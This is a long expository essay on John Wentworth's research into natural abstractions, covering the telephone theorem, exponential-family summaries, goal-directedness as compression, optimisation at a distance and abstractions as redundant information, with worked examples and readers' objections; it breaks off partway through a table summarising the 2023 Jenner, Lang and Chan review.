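In the game of Telephone, people stand in a line and each whispers to the next what they think they heard. A listener who is unsure whether the word was "dish" or "fish" still knows a good deal about it, but by the end of a long line the original word is usually lost. Wentworth turned this into a result about physical systems in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021).

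Call the original message M₀ and the message after n whispers Mₙ. Each person hears only the one before, so no whisper can add information about the original:

I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) ≤ I(M₀; Mₙ)

Mutual information never rises along the line and can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each step loses almost nothing. Any information that survives a very long line must therefore pass through nearly all the later steps almost perfectly.

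The theorem also describes what carries this information. Suppose that one step, from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁, loses nothing at all. Someone who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁, because everything in Mₙ₊₁ about M₀ came through Mₙ. Since the step lost nothing, the reverse is also true: someone who knows Mₙ₊₁ learns nothing more from Mₙ. Both people must therefore make the same forecast of the original message:

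P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of messages that can occur together. Let f(Mₙ) be the forecast based on one message and g(Mₙ₊₁) the forecast based on the next. Then f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and f(Mₙ) contains everything that Mₙ tells about M₀. Wentworth calls this equation a deterministic constraint. In the game, the constraint might be that every message is the same length as the one before, in which case the length survives even if the words don't.

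A message of two bits shows both halves of the theorem. Each bit starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Every person passes on the first bit correctly but flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit differs from the original with probability

pₙ = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2

and the whole message has 2 − H(pₙ) bits of information about the original, where H(pₙ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability pₙ.

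| Steps | Probability that the second bit is wrong | Information about the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 bits |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.53 bits |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.32 bits |
| 5 | 0.34 | 1.08 bits |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.01 bits |

The first step destroys almost half a bit of information. After ten steps, the second bit carries almost no information, so later steps destroy little more. The remaining information approaches exactly one bit, which the first position carries unchanged.

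To apply this to the world, Wentworth replaces the people with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a causal graph from the rest, so that the inside and the outside are independent once the blanket is known. Around a hot toaster, successive layers of air form nested blankets, and a thermometer across the room receives only the information they pass on. If the air is cooler than the toaster by a predictable amount, this loses no information, because one can correct for the difference. Unpredictable air currents do destroy information. For a box of gas, the layers can be snapshots at successive times, and the constraints are the conservation of energy, volume and the number of molecules.

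Information can also survive when no single step preserves it exactly. Wentworth imagines someone who cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and keeps doing the same with each new piece. If every cut has a random error of about 1 centimetre, a single string is typically off by about 3.2 centimetres after ten rounds. But the errors largely cancel in the average of the 1,024 strings, which stays within about 1 centimetre of the original length however many rounds follow. The average changes less in each round, so it becomes a deterministic constraint in the limit. Wentworth suspected, but did not know, that all constraints that appear only in the limit work roughly like this.

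### What the theorem leaves open

One reader gave a self-described "uncharitable summary" of the theorem. It said that keeping the forecast P(M₀ | Mₙ) is enough to predict M₀ as well as possible from Mₙ, which is true by definition, and that a quantity that can only fall, but not below zero, eventually stops falling much. The reader found the proof interesting but saw no general way to get from it to quantities like temperature and pressure. They also noticed that the theorem is about what can be inferred about one fixed source from distant layers. Wentworth wanted a summary of a nearby object that could be used for predictions about every distant place, and the theorem doesn't prove that a small one exists.

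The theorem also sets no limit on how much information can survive. If a line of people passed on a million bits perfectly, all million would count as deterministic constraints. In the extreme case of a frictionless billiard table, if the layers are exact snapshots, each one determines the next and the one before, so no information is lost. In Wentworth's gas example, details are lost because quantum uncertainty keeps entering and chaos amplifies it.

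The proof covers a step that loses no information at all, but real systems may approach that point only slowly. In a reply under *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), a commenter who appears to be Wentworth admits he underestimated how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations.

### What a small summary implies about the probabilities

Six weeks before the telephone post, Wentworth published *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021). Its argument runs in the opposite direction, assuming that a small summary exists and working out what form the probabilities must then take.

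Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias θ a hundred times. To estimate θ they need to remember only the number of heads, k, and can forget the order. Statisticians call k a sufficient statistic, because it keeps everything the data reveal about θ. For n flips, the probability of a particular sequence is

θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = (1 − θ)ⁿ · exp( k · ln(θ/(1 − θ)) )

On the right, the results of the flips appear only through k, which is multiplied by a number that depends only on the bias. Distributions with this structure form an exponential family. The general form is

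P(x | θ) = (1/Z(θ)) · exp( f(θ) · Σ g(xᵢ) ) · Π h(xᵢ)

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and Σ g(xᵢ) is the summary. For the coin, g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. For a normal distribution, g(x) = (x, x²), so two running totals are enough to estimate the mean and the variance, however much data arrives.

Koopman, Pitman and Darmois independently found in the 1930s that, for independent samples from one distribution with an unknown parameter θ, only exponential families have a sufficient statistic (a summary that keeps all the information the data hold about θ) that stays the same size as the data grow. *KPD is a weak obstruction* includes the condition that the range of possible values must not depend on θ. If the samples are drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, the largest one is a sufficient statistic, even though these distributions are not an exponential family.

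A commenter on Wentworth's post asked what "size" means here, since one can pack any list of numbers into a single number. For instance, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324. Wentworth's proof uses derivatives, so it applies only to smooth summaries, and this trick is not smooth.

His generalisation drops the requirement of repeated independent samples and lets the variables influence one another, as long as each directly interacts with only a few others. If D numbers summarise all the system's information about θ, then all but a few of the variables must fit the exponential form. If the variables are independent and follow the same distribution, and there are more than D of them, there are no exceptions. If they are independent but follow different distributions, there are at most D exceptions. In a causal graph where each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket,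 there are fewer than k²D exceptions. A graph wired like a circuit of NAND gates has k = 6, so with a million variables and a summary of ten numbers, there would be fewer than 360 exceptions.

The proof compares how well θ and some reference value θ₀ explain the data. For independent variables, the logarithm of this comparison is a sum with one term for each variable:

ln( P(x | θ) / P(x | θ₀) ) = Σ ln( P(xᵢ | θ) / P(xᵢ | θ₀) )

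If D numbers are enough to determine this sum for every θ, its terms can't all vary in unrelated ways. Each variable that affects the sum in its own way takes up one of the D numbers, so at most D variables can do that. The others must share the same few patterns, and the summary can add up their contributions. In a causal graph the terms share variables, so each exception can make its neighbours exceptions too.

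Wentworth hoped to combine this with the telephone theorem. In a comment on the telephone post, subtitled *Information At A Distance Is Mediated By Deterministic Constraints*, he explained that the generalised theorem doesn't rule out large summaries, but narrows down the possibilities once something else does. He was looking for simple, common conditions that would rule them out, and one candidate was a small number of deterministic constraints.

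The combination would also have given Wentworth a way to store an abstraction on a computer. A full table of probabilities for distant events is enormous, while an exponential family needs only the functions f, g and h. Physicists already use this form for a gas at a fixed temperature, where the probability of each detailed state is proportional to exp(−E/k_BT). Here E is the energy, T is the temperature and k_B is a physical constant. The energy is both the conserved quantity and the summary in the exponent. Wentworth expected a similar connection in other systems but couldn't yet satisfactorily explain when or why it would hold.

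### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth announced the wider project on 6 April 2021, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis combines three claims, about the physical world, human concepts, and minds in general. He proposed a different kind of experiment for each.

| Name | Claim | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away | Simulate something realistic in detail and measure how many dimensions survive at a distance |
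| Human-compatibility | These summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language | Run the same kind of simulation and check whether people recognise the summaries |
| Convergence | Many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries | Train a system in a simulated world with known abstractions and look for them inside it |

The claims can fail separately. A gas would still have a small summary if nobody had ever thought of temperature, and people might use concepts that have little to do with which information matters far away. In his AXRP interview, Wentworth insisted on distinguishing the structure of the world from the internal organisation of a mind. Without that distinction, the claim that one comes to reflect the other would be trivial.

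He considered abstractability and human-compatibility to be empirical claims. For convergence, he wanted theorems about which minds learn which abstractions in which environments, though he wasn't yet sure what those theorems should be. He planned to train various systems, see what they learned, build a theory that fitted the results, and then test it on new cases.

The project needed better algorithms before it could start on realistic simulations. Working out exactly which information matters at a distance is #P-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as counting all the solutions to a hard puzzle. The 50,000-variable network avoided this because its simple equations reduce the problem to ordinary matrix calculations. It was an early test of abstractability, but the network was random and contained nothing a person could recognise and no mind that could learn.

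Wentworth's ultimate goal was a tool that could find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard format, "like a thermometer for abstractions". The final test would be to point it at the real world and see whether it returned things like trees and cars. One reviewer complained that the post didn't make clear what would count as success or failure.

The hypothesis mattered to Wentworth because people care about trees, cars and other people rather than the positions of particles. If an AI system learned the same concepts, its designers could use them to specify what they wanted. Otherwise, they would first need a way to translate human concepts into the system's own.

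He cited the success of science as evidence that the world abstracts well. Countless things could affect how fast a sled goes down a hill, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen variables gets a consistent speed. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader replied that this supports only a "useful abstraction hypothesis", which says that good summaries exist. Alignment becomes much easier only if a "unique abstraction hypothesis" is also true, so that people and AI systems end up with the same summaries. The reader saw competing scientific schools as evidence against uniqueness. The simulated network is some evidence for it, since two distant groups needed nearly the same summary, but both groups were in the same artificial world and neither was a mind.

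Another reader doubted that physical noise could explain concepts such as "humorous" or "accurate". A document about an ancient event may be accurate even if all the other evidence has disappeared, so its accuracy no longer predictably affects anything. Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems doesn't produce every human concept. He thought that keeping only the information that matters far away would still explain "accurate", but only in a model that includes people's maps of the world and how those maps correspond to it.

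The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, funded the project, and Wentworth planned to reassess it after six months. In the *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* update of September 2021, he listed the telephone post as one of the three main write-ups of his results. He had not yet built the thermometer, and most of the evidence from trained neural networks came later.

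## 2020–2022: describing a system by its goal

Wentworth's examples of summaries were mostly physical quantities such as energy and voltage. To predict people, animals and some machines, observers often summarize them by their goals instead. Someone watching a chess champion play a beginner can predict who will win without being able to predict the champion's next move. In November 2020, Shimi claimed that modelling a system by its goal is a natural abstraction, because the goal describes the system in compressed form.

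He thought this would help an embedded agent, which has to represent itself and others with little computation and work out where each of them ends and the rest of the world begins. He also expected such a basic abstraction to teach researchers how to study abstractions in general. But nobody had a clear account of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is well described as pursuing a goal. It was unclear, for example, what should count as a goal, or how having one differs from being good at achieving it.

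Shimi connects the idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to its parts. The design stance assumes the system will do what it was designed to do, so an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. The intentional stance assumes the system wants something, has beliefs about the world, and acts sensibly given both. Anyone who knows chess can predict that a chess program will not give away its queen for nothing, though few people could predict this from its code and nobody could from the currents in its chips. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts it well, whatever is inside it.

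### What a goal saves on a grid

A robot on a 16-by-16 grid makes 20 moves, each one cell north, south, east or west. Choosing among four directions takes 2 bits, so a list of the moves takes 40 bits.

Now suppose the robot is heading for a particular cell, and always moves east or west until it reaches the right column, then north or south. An observer who knows this rule and the starting cell only has to name the target. There are 256 cells, so this takes 8 bits.

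The target alone would not be enough to predict every move. If the target is 12 cells east and 8 cells north, the robot has 125,970 shortest routes to it, and specifying one takes about 17 more bits. The rule supplies those bits, but an observer who only wants to know where the robot will end up doesn't need them.

A fair comparison has to include the cost of stating the rule, say 30 bits, and the cost of correcting its mistakes. The observer can keep a list of exceptions. Each entry gives the number of the move, which takes 4.4 bits, and which of the other three directions the robot took, which takes 1.6. Marking the end of the list takes another 4.4 bits. After each exception, the rule carries on from wherever the robot is. For k exceptions the total is about

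30 + 8 + 4.4 + 6k bits

If the robot makes ten trips to ten different targets, the observer has to state the rule only once, which works out to 3 bits per trip.

| Exceptions per trip | List of moves | Goal description, one trip | Goal description, per trip over ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 bits | 42 bits | 15 bits |
| 2 | 40 bits | 54 bits | 27 bits |
| 4 | 40 bits | 66 bits | 39 bits |
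| 5 | 40 bits | 72 bits | 45 bits |

For a single trip, the goal description saves no bits even if the robot never breaks the rule. Over ten trips, it saves bits as long as the robot breaks the rule no more than four times per trip. A robot that moved at random would break the rule for any given target about 15 times in 20 moves, and describing its path by that target would take more than 100 bits.

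The figure of 30 bits is invented, and the true number depends on the language the observer uses to write the rule. But once the rule is fixed, 256 targets can account for at most 256 of the roughly one trillion possible paths. A random path has less than one chance in four billion of fitting any target perfectly, so a perfect fit is strong evidence that the goal description captures something real.

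The goal also describes trips the robot hasn't made yet. If the robot starts in another corner, the old list of moves is useless, but an observer who knows the target can still predict the new route.

### Goals about trees, and agents made of atoms

Wentworth added several connections between goals and abstraction in the comments on Shimi's post. One is that people's goals concern trees rather than atoms, so a description of what somebody wants has to use abstractions that the person already has.

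He also expected agents with different goals to find the same abstractions useful. A logger and a birdwatcher want different things from a forest, but both need to know where the trees are. Computing power is limited and most influences are local, so almost any agent should benefit from discarding detail, and its model should depend little on its goal. Shimi agreed with both points. Neither man offered a proof. The second point is close to the convergence claim that Wentworth announced five months later as part of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

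Finally, Wentworth roughly defined an embedded agent as a low-level system that abstracts into a goal-directed one and can pursue its goal in many environments that call for different behaviour. The atoms in a cat follow the laws of physics and have no goals. "The cat wants the fish" is a statement in a smaller model, and its accuracy depends on how well that model predicts the cat's behaviour.

### Bacteria that seek sugar

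In a 2022 AXRP interview, Wentworth said his interest in agency began with two systems that people describe by their goals. One was the bacterium *E. coli*. If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of water, the bacteria in the tray soon gather around it. Biologists say the bacteria collect information, model their surroundings and decide where to go.

Each bacterium tracks the sugar concentration as it swims. It keeps going while the concentration is rising, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. At this scale each measurement is very noisy, so the bacterium has to rely on the trend over time.

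"It wants sugar" and "it swims until the concentration falls, then tumbles" both predict that the bacteria will end up near the cube. The second description is nearly as short and predicts more, including the zigzag path. It also predicts that the bacteria would gather around a useless chemical that set off their sugar sensor, which the goal does not. The goal becomes more useful when the mechanism is too complicated to follow. The full biochemical model of a cell with about 4,400 genes is a huge set of equations, which Wentworth compares to the inside of a neural network. Biologists think about the cell in terms of goals, but they have no method for deriving those goals from the equations, and Wentworth wants to find one.

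### Markets that nobody can exploit

Financial markets were Wentworth's other starting point, and they raised a problem for the usual mathematics of goals. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. According to the coherence theorems, an agent must behave this way if nobody can drain it of money through a series of trades. Under the efficient market hypothesis, nobody can reliably extract money from a financial market. A market should therefore have a utility function, and Wentworth tried to find it.

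Instead, he found a result that economists call the non-existence of a representative agent. Even an ideal market that nobody can exploit may have no utility function, because the trades it accepts can depend on its history.

In a small invented market, for example, Ann always wants 80 per cent of her portfolio's value in Apple shares and the rest in Google, while Bob always wants 20 per cent in Apple. Together they start with 100 shares of each company. Outsiders then give them another 200 of each. We make this a gift to keep the arithmetic short. The table compares two ways of dividing the new shares.

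| | Ann | Bob | Total | Google shares per Apple share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 Apple, 20 Google | 20 Apple, 80 Google | 100 of each | 1 |
| Equal gifts | 240 Apple, 60 Google | 60 Apple, 240 Google | 300 of each | 1 |
| Ann gets most | 280 Apple, 140 Google | 20 Apple, 160 Google | 300 of each | 2 |

In the last row, an Apple share is worth two Google shares. Ann's 280 Apple shares are then worth 560 Google shares, which is 80 per cent of her total of 700, so she has no reason to trade further. The same is true of Bob.

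Both histories leave the market with 300 shares of each company, but the price of Apple is twice as high when Ann has most of the wealth. A utility function defined on the market's total holdings would have to give the same price both times, so the market doesn't have one. An outsider still can't exploit the market by taking shares and giving nothing back, because that would make Ann or Bob worse off, and that trader would refuse.

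The market's total holdings therefore leave out the distribution of wealth, which matters for predicting prices. Wentworth regards ideal agents as a limiting case that real ones approximate, humans more closely than bacteria and bacteria far more closely than rocks. When a real system that nobody can exploit doesn't fit the theory of ideal agents, he takes this as evidence that the theory needs correcting. In the market's case, the theorems had tacitly assumed that preferences don't depend on history.

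### Maximising utility as shortening a description

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Wentworth (2021) looked for a link between goals and information theory. He started from the idea that optimising means pushing the world from many possible states into a few. For example, a builder can start with lumber piled in many different ways and finish with a house each time.

The link relies on codes. An efficient code gives short names to common things, as Morse code does when it uses a single dot for E. If a model M₂ gives the state x a probability P(x | M₂), the best code for that model uses

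−log₂ P(x | M₂)

bits for x. Normally one would choose a model that is true. Wentworth instead chooses one in which the states the agent wants are the probable ones, so that they get the short names. For a utility function u and any positive number α, let

P(x | M₂) = 2^(α·u(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^(α·u(x)) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

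−log₂ P(x | M₂) = log₂ Z − α·u(x)

Neither Z nor α depends on what the agent does, so raising the expected utility shortens the expected description. The action with the highest expected utility is therefore also the one with the shortest expected description.

For the builder, take four states and set α to 1, so that Z = 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8.

| State | Utility | Probability under M₂ | Description |
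|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Half-built house | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Stacked lumber | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Scattered lumber | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |

The length of each outcome's description, in bits, is 3 minus the outcome's utility. Suppose an ambitious plan has an 80 per cent chance of producing a finished house and a 20 per cent chance of leaving only stacked lumber. Its expected utility is 1.6, so its expected description length is 1.4 bits. A cautious plan that always produces a half-built house has a utility of 1 and a description length of 2 bits, so both measures favour the ambitious plan.

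The expected description also splits into two parts. If M₁ is the distribution of outcomes that a plan really produces, then

expected description = H(M₁) + D(M₁‖M₂)

Here H is the entropy and D is the KL divergence. For the ambitious plan the two parts are 0.72 and 0.68 bits.

Wentworth interprets an agent that maximises utility as one that tries to make the world look like M₂. This interpretation is incomplete when the agent can also change the entropy. A builder who matched M₂ exactly would finish the house only half the time, and the expected description would be 1.75 bits, compared with 1 bit for a builder who always finished it. Wentworth's solution is to put the spare randomness into the model. If an agent can decide a question by a coin or a die, the model includes a throw of both every time, and the agent chooses only which result to use. The total entropy is then the same either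 way, so the agent can affect only the divergence.

Readers questioned how far the equivalence goes. One pointed out that utility could in principle grow without limit as the number of paperclips grows, while no description can be shorter than zero bits. Wentworth answered that only differences in description length matter. If each extra paperclip saves one bit, a world with 1,000 paperclips takes one bit less to describe than a world with 999, even in the limit where both descriptions are infinitely long.

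Another reader imagined someone who likes three quarters of the states of a 100-bit world. Naming one of those states still takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying this person barely compresses the world. The reader thought this made the equivalence nearly empty. Wentworth considered it a strength, because such a person is easy to satisfy and leaves plenty of room for what others want. The reader then compared putting ten heavy rocks on the top row of a shelf with putting them on the bottom row. Both narrow down the rocks' positions by the same amount, but the top row takes more work. Wentworth replied that the energy could have served some other purpose, so the model has to include the rest of the world, where it could have been used.

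The idea may not be new. Wentworth suspected that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already said all this, and a commenter later matched the formula to a term in Friston's theory of how agents choose actions.

The bits in this result describe the state of the world, whereas the 8 bits on the grid described what the robot did. The result therefore doesn't show that a goal is a short description of an agent. It also holds for every utility function, so it can't distinguish systems that have goals from systems that don't.

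### Every behaviour maximises something

The main objection to defining goals by utility is that any system maximises some utility function. If a function assigns 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else, the system maximises it perfectly. Even a rock lying still meets this definition. Shimi concluded that utility functions are too general to capture what people mean by goals, and that a definition of goal-directedness would have to add some structure to them.

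Description length helps make claims about a system's goal testable. A utility function built to fit the grid robot's behavior has to contain all 20 moves, so it takes 40 bits plus the instruction "do exactly this", which is slightly longer than the list of moves. Such a function can be built for any behavior, but it never saves bits. The claim that some goal predicts the robot's moves in fewer bits than the list, counting the rule and the exceptions, can be false.

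But not every short description is a goal. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) describes an agent that always chooses actions beginning with the letter A. This rule is very short, and the agent could follow it by searching through its options and picking the best one. Shah still didn't want to count it as a goal, though he had no theory that would exclude it.

A goal may also look like the best description only because nobody knows the mechanism. People once explained the complexity of living things by a designer's intentions. The theory of natural selection allowed more detailed predictions, such as how fast a species can change, without referring to those intentions. Shah suspected that people sometimes default to talking about the goals of a future AI system because they don't know how it will work. So a goal description has to improve on the best mechanical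 description, as well as on a bare list of moves. By that standard, the bacterium's search for sugar is a weak example of a goal, because the rule for swimming and tumbling is so short.

### Optimisation at a distance

Wentworth himself excluded the rock by requiring that an agent's goal concern something far away. Wentworth (2022), in *Optimization at a Distance*, credits Shimi with suggesting this a couple of years earlier. In *Locality of goals*, Shimi had asked how far from a system one must look to check whether it has achieved its goal. A simple thermostat's own temperature reading is enough, but checking most human goals requires looking at the outside world.

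The usual picture of an agent is a boundary in a causal graph, where the arrows going in are observations and the arrows going out are actions. But the molecules in a person's hair constantly bump into air molecules, and nobody would call each bump an action. Where to draw the boundary is also unclear, since drivers often feel that the car is part of them. And one can draw a boundary around a rock and say that the rock "wants" to do whatever it does.

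Wentworth requires many layers of variables between the agent and whatever it is optimising. For a host planning a party, the layers might be the states of the world at each moment between now and the party. By the telephone theorem, only information that passes through the layers almost perfectly can reach the end. Wentworth defines the agent's actions as the information that gets from the agent to its distant target, and its observations as the information that gets back. This definition excludes the collisions of hair and air, apart from their effect on quantities such as temperature. It also makes the exact boundary of the agent matter less. If the host phones the guests, the date and address are in the signal whether the boundary is at the host's skin or around the phone.

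Wentworth had at first objected to Shimi's suggestion that any distant goal can be turned into a nearby one. If the agent cares about a distant outcome X, one can give each action A the utility

u′(A) = E[ u(X) | do(A) ]

where do(A) means that the agent performs A. Suppose the host wants as many guests as possible and each invitation brings 0.6 guests on average. The host then also maximises 0.6 times the number of invitations, which is a goal about the host's own actions.

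Wentworth later decided that this is harmless, because the conversion doesn't generally work in reverse. If the host starts every invitation with the letter A, and this doesn't affect who comes, then no preference about the party explains the habit. The same argument excludes Shah's agent, provided the names of its actions make no difference far away. A definition also has to exclude goals that rate all parties equally, since every possible action maximises them. Wentworth acknowledged that he had not yet shown that some systems optimise at a distance while others don't.

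A reader objected that bacteria seek sugar that is right next to them. Wentworth answered that a bacterium is optimising its own future state, which is far away in time. But a rock also has a future state, and another reader suggested that rocks are very good at remaining rocks. The two cases differ when the surroundings change. Bacteria will find the sugar wherever someone drops it, while a rock does not adjust. Wentworth agreed that an optimiser has to cope with such changes and said his post did not yet cover this condition.

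Shimi liked the post but thought it avoided the harder problem of incompetent agents. It is easy to tell a rock from a human, but much harder to recognise the goal of something that often fails, particularly with little data. The same problem arises on the grid. If a robot is trying to reach a cell but makes six wrong moves in 20, describing it by its goal takes a longer description than listing its moves, even though the goal is real.

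### Behaviour or internal structure

In 2020 Shimi argued that whether a system such as this robot counts as goal-directed should depend only on its behaviour. Researchers wanted to use the concept to predict whether AI systems would be safe and useful, which depends only on what the systems do. If two systems behaved identically but one counted as more goal-directed, the concept would be a poor predictor.

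Wentworth replied that this gets the causes backwards. A goal produces behaviour, but other things can produce the same behaviour, so nothing follows about how to define the goal. He also thought the concept was most important when applied to humans. Designers who want an AI system to do what people want first need to know what it means for people to want something, and it is much less clear that behaviour determines this. Shimi accepted most of the criticism but still favoured a definition based on behaviour.

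Shah illustrates the difference between the two views with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One finds the best move by looking ahead through the possible replies, and the other looks up each position in a table of correct moves. They play identically, but only the first seems to be trying to win. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly and the second plays terribly.

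A defender of the behavioural view can accept this, since the programs do behave differently under the new rules. The definition then has to include what a system would do in situations that never arise. The philosopher Matthew Tugby finds it hard to write such a definition without counterexamples, circularity or triviality, and compares the problem to defining properties such as fragility. If we define a fragile glass as one that would break when struck, a fragile glass packed in foam is a counterexample, because it might not break. Similarly, a mouse that wants cheese may not go to it if a cat is in the way. Adding "unless something interferes with the mouse's goal" would make the definition circular.

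In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject both sides' hope of an objective measure. A mouse's run towards a piece of cheese doesn't show whether it wants that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Looking inside the mouse may not help, because different brains can implement the same goal in different ways, and a mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese at all. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model the observer brings to it.

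This matters for Shimi's claim because an abstraction is natural only if different observers would arrive at about the same one. The mouse example is a better argument against there being one exact goal than against observers roughly agreeing. Observers who disagree about what the mouse wants will still mostly agree that it will run to the cheese tomorrow. They would disagree about a mouse that has just eaten, so how much they agree depends on which situations they need to predict.

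Wentworth hoped to connect behaviour and structure with a theorem. A table of moves for noughts and crosses needs at most 3⁹ = 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares has three possible contents. But each new set of rules may need another table, while a program that looks ahead needs only the rules. A system with limited memory that does well under enough different rules therefore can't be storing every answer.

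Thomas Kwa, a commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post, stated the general version and offered $5,000 to anyone who could make it precise and prove it before Wentworth did. The statement to be proved is that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a process that searches for good actions, with the probability approaching 1 as the system becomes larger or better at steering. A few months later, *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) treated Kwa's statement as a problem that was still open.

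## 2022–2023: information stored in many places, and two critical reviews

Keeping only the information that matters far away requires deciding what counts as far. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on distance. By that criterion, an abstraction is information that one could recover from many separate parts of a system.

His main example is a gear spinning in a gearbox. Every small patch of metal turns with the gear, so anyone who measures the atoms in one patch and averages out their jiggling can work out how fast the whole gear is turning. They can then predict the motion of every other patch. They can't work out the exact velocity of one atom from other patches, because those patches don't contain that information. The criterion also applies to separate objects. Someone who doesn't know what pencils are made of can break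 open almost any pencil and then predict what is inside the others.

### Redrawing the parts one at a time

To make this precise, Wentworth imagined forgetting the parts one by one. Start with a system of parts X₁ to Xₙ and a probability distribution over their states. Pick a part at random, forget its state, and draw a new state from the probabilities it has given all the other parts. Then pick another part, and keep going. The redundant information is whatever the final states still reveal about the original ones:

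redundant information = I(X⁰; X^∞)

where X⁰ is the system at the start and X^∞ is the system after endless redraws.

In his smallest example, the two parts are a coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, each part can be restored from the other, and the one bit is never lost. If the record is wrong one time in ten, every redraw may introduce an error, so the information fades exactly as the second bit does in the game of Telephone, and almost none is left after 100 redraws.

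Information lasts longer when more parts share it. Suppose a machine passes a row of eleven small magnets through a strong field, which points up or down with equal probability. Each magnet independently has a 0.9 probability of ending up aligned with the field. Nine end up pointing up and two down. If we redraw the direction of one of those two based on the other ten, the odds that the field pointed up are still 9⁸ to 1 (about 43 million to 1). The redrawn magnet will therefore point up with a probability of almost exactly 0.9, and nothing in the row records that it used to point down.

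After 50 redraws, any given magnet has less than a 1 per cent chance of having escaped. The row has lost almost all information about which magnets pointed the wrong way, but the chance that the majority has changed is below 4 per cent. With an odd number of magnets, a redraw can change the majority only if the other magnets are evenly split, and then it does so half the time. For 2m + 1 magnets, the probability per redraw is

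½ · C(2m, m) · 0.09ᵐ

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to split 2m magnets evenly.

| Magnets | Average number of redraws between changes of majority |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 41 |
| 11 | 1,340 |
| 21 | 310,000 |
| 101 | 4 × 10²³ |

Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the samples to stop depending on the starting point quickly, but in large models this often takes exponentially long, and Wentworth was interested in what made it slow.

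Information about a measured length is lost faster than information about the direction of the field. Wentworth also considers a stick and a set of noisy measurements of it. He resamples the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length, and repeats. With 100 measurements that are each off by about 1 centimetre, one round typically shifts the length by about 1.4 millimetres. These shifts form a random walk, which moves the length by about 14 centimetres after 10,000 rounds. With a million measurements, 10,000 rounds would shift it by only 1.4 millimetres.

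After enough redraws, any finite row of magnets no longer shows even which way most of them first pointed, so Wentworth defined redundant information for systems with infinitely many parts. The result can then depend on whether the number of parts or the number of redraws grows faster. He ignored this problem in the post, hoping a mathematician would resolve it later.

### From redundancy back to distance

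Wentworth argued that this criterion leads to the same summaries as the one based on distance. By the telephone theorem, information can travel through infinitely many layers only if one can compute it from each layer alone. Redrawing a part of one layer can't destroy such information, because the other layers still contain it and the redrawn part has to be consistent with them. Information that travels far is therefore redundant. Once someone knows how fast the gear is turning, the rattling of one chunk of metal doesn't help them predict the rattling of a distant chunk.

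The telephone theorem gives a different summary for every way of dividing the surroundings into layers. The redundant information would be a single summary that works for all of them. Wentworth was encouraged that two different intuitions had led to the same result. The first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis says that a much smaller summary contains everything that matters far away. Wentworth wrote that this part was "now basically proven", although he listed several loose ends, including the size of the summary.

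Readers of the post questioned the procedure's assumptions. One pointed out that redrawing requires probabilities, which depend on what an observer already knows, so different observers might find different abstractions. The same reader noted that the pencil example starts with a list of pencils, although the theory was supposed to explain why "pencil" is a good way to group things. Another asked whether blobs of random noise would count as a natural category. Wentworth answered that if the blobs have the same average and spread, those two numbers are the abstraction, and that there is no abstraction if the blobs share nothing. He expected mathematical concepts such as "group" to need something beyond mutual information.

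### Nine claims instead of three

In March 2023, Jenner, Lang and Chan published *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of the programme. They had discussed it with Wentworth and shown him a draft. They split his hypothesis into two parts: the universality hypothesis, that many minds learn similar abstractions, and the redundant information hypothesis, that these abstractions are functions of redundant information. The first could be true even if the second were false. They then divided the whole hypothesis into nine claims.

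| Part | Claim | Example or comment |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Small summaries of large systems work well | Engineers can treat a chip as a logic circuit |
| Universality | Most minds use parts of the same small stock of information | No mind tracks the thermal motion of one atom in a gear |
| Universality | The abstractions they use are roughly discrete | Minds track a gear's speed and its temperature, not arbitrary mixtures of the two |
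| Universality | General-purpose minds can learn any of them | Someone who has never seen snow learns the concept from a few examples |
| Universality | People and machine-learning models both use them | The chess program AlphaZero learned some human chess concepts |
| Redundancy | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Any patch of a gear reveals its speed |
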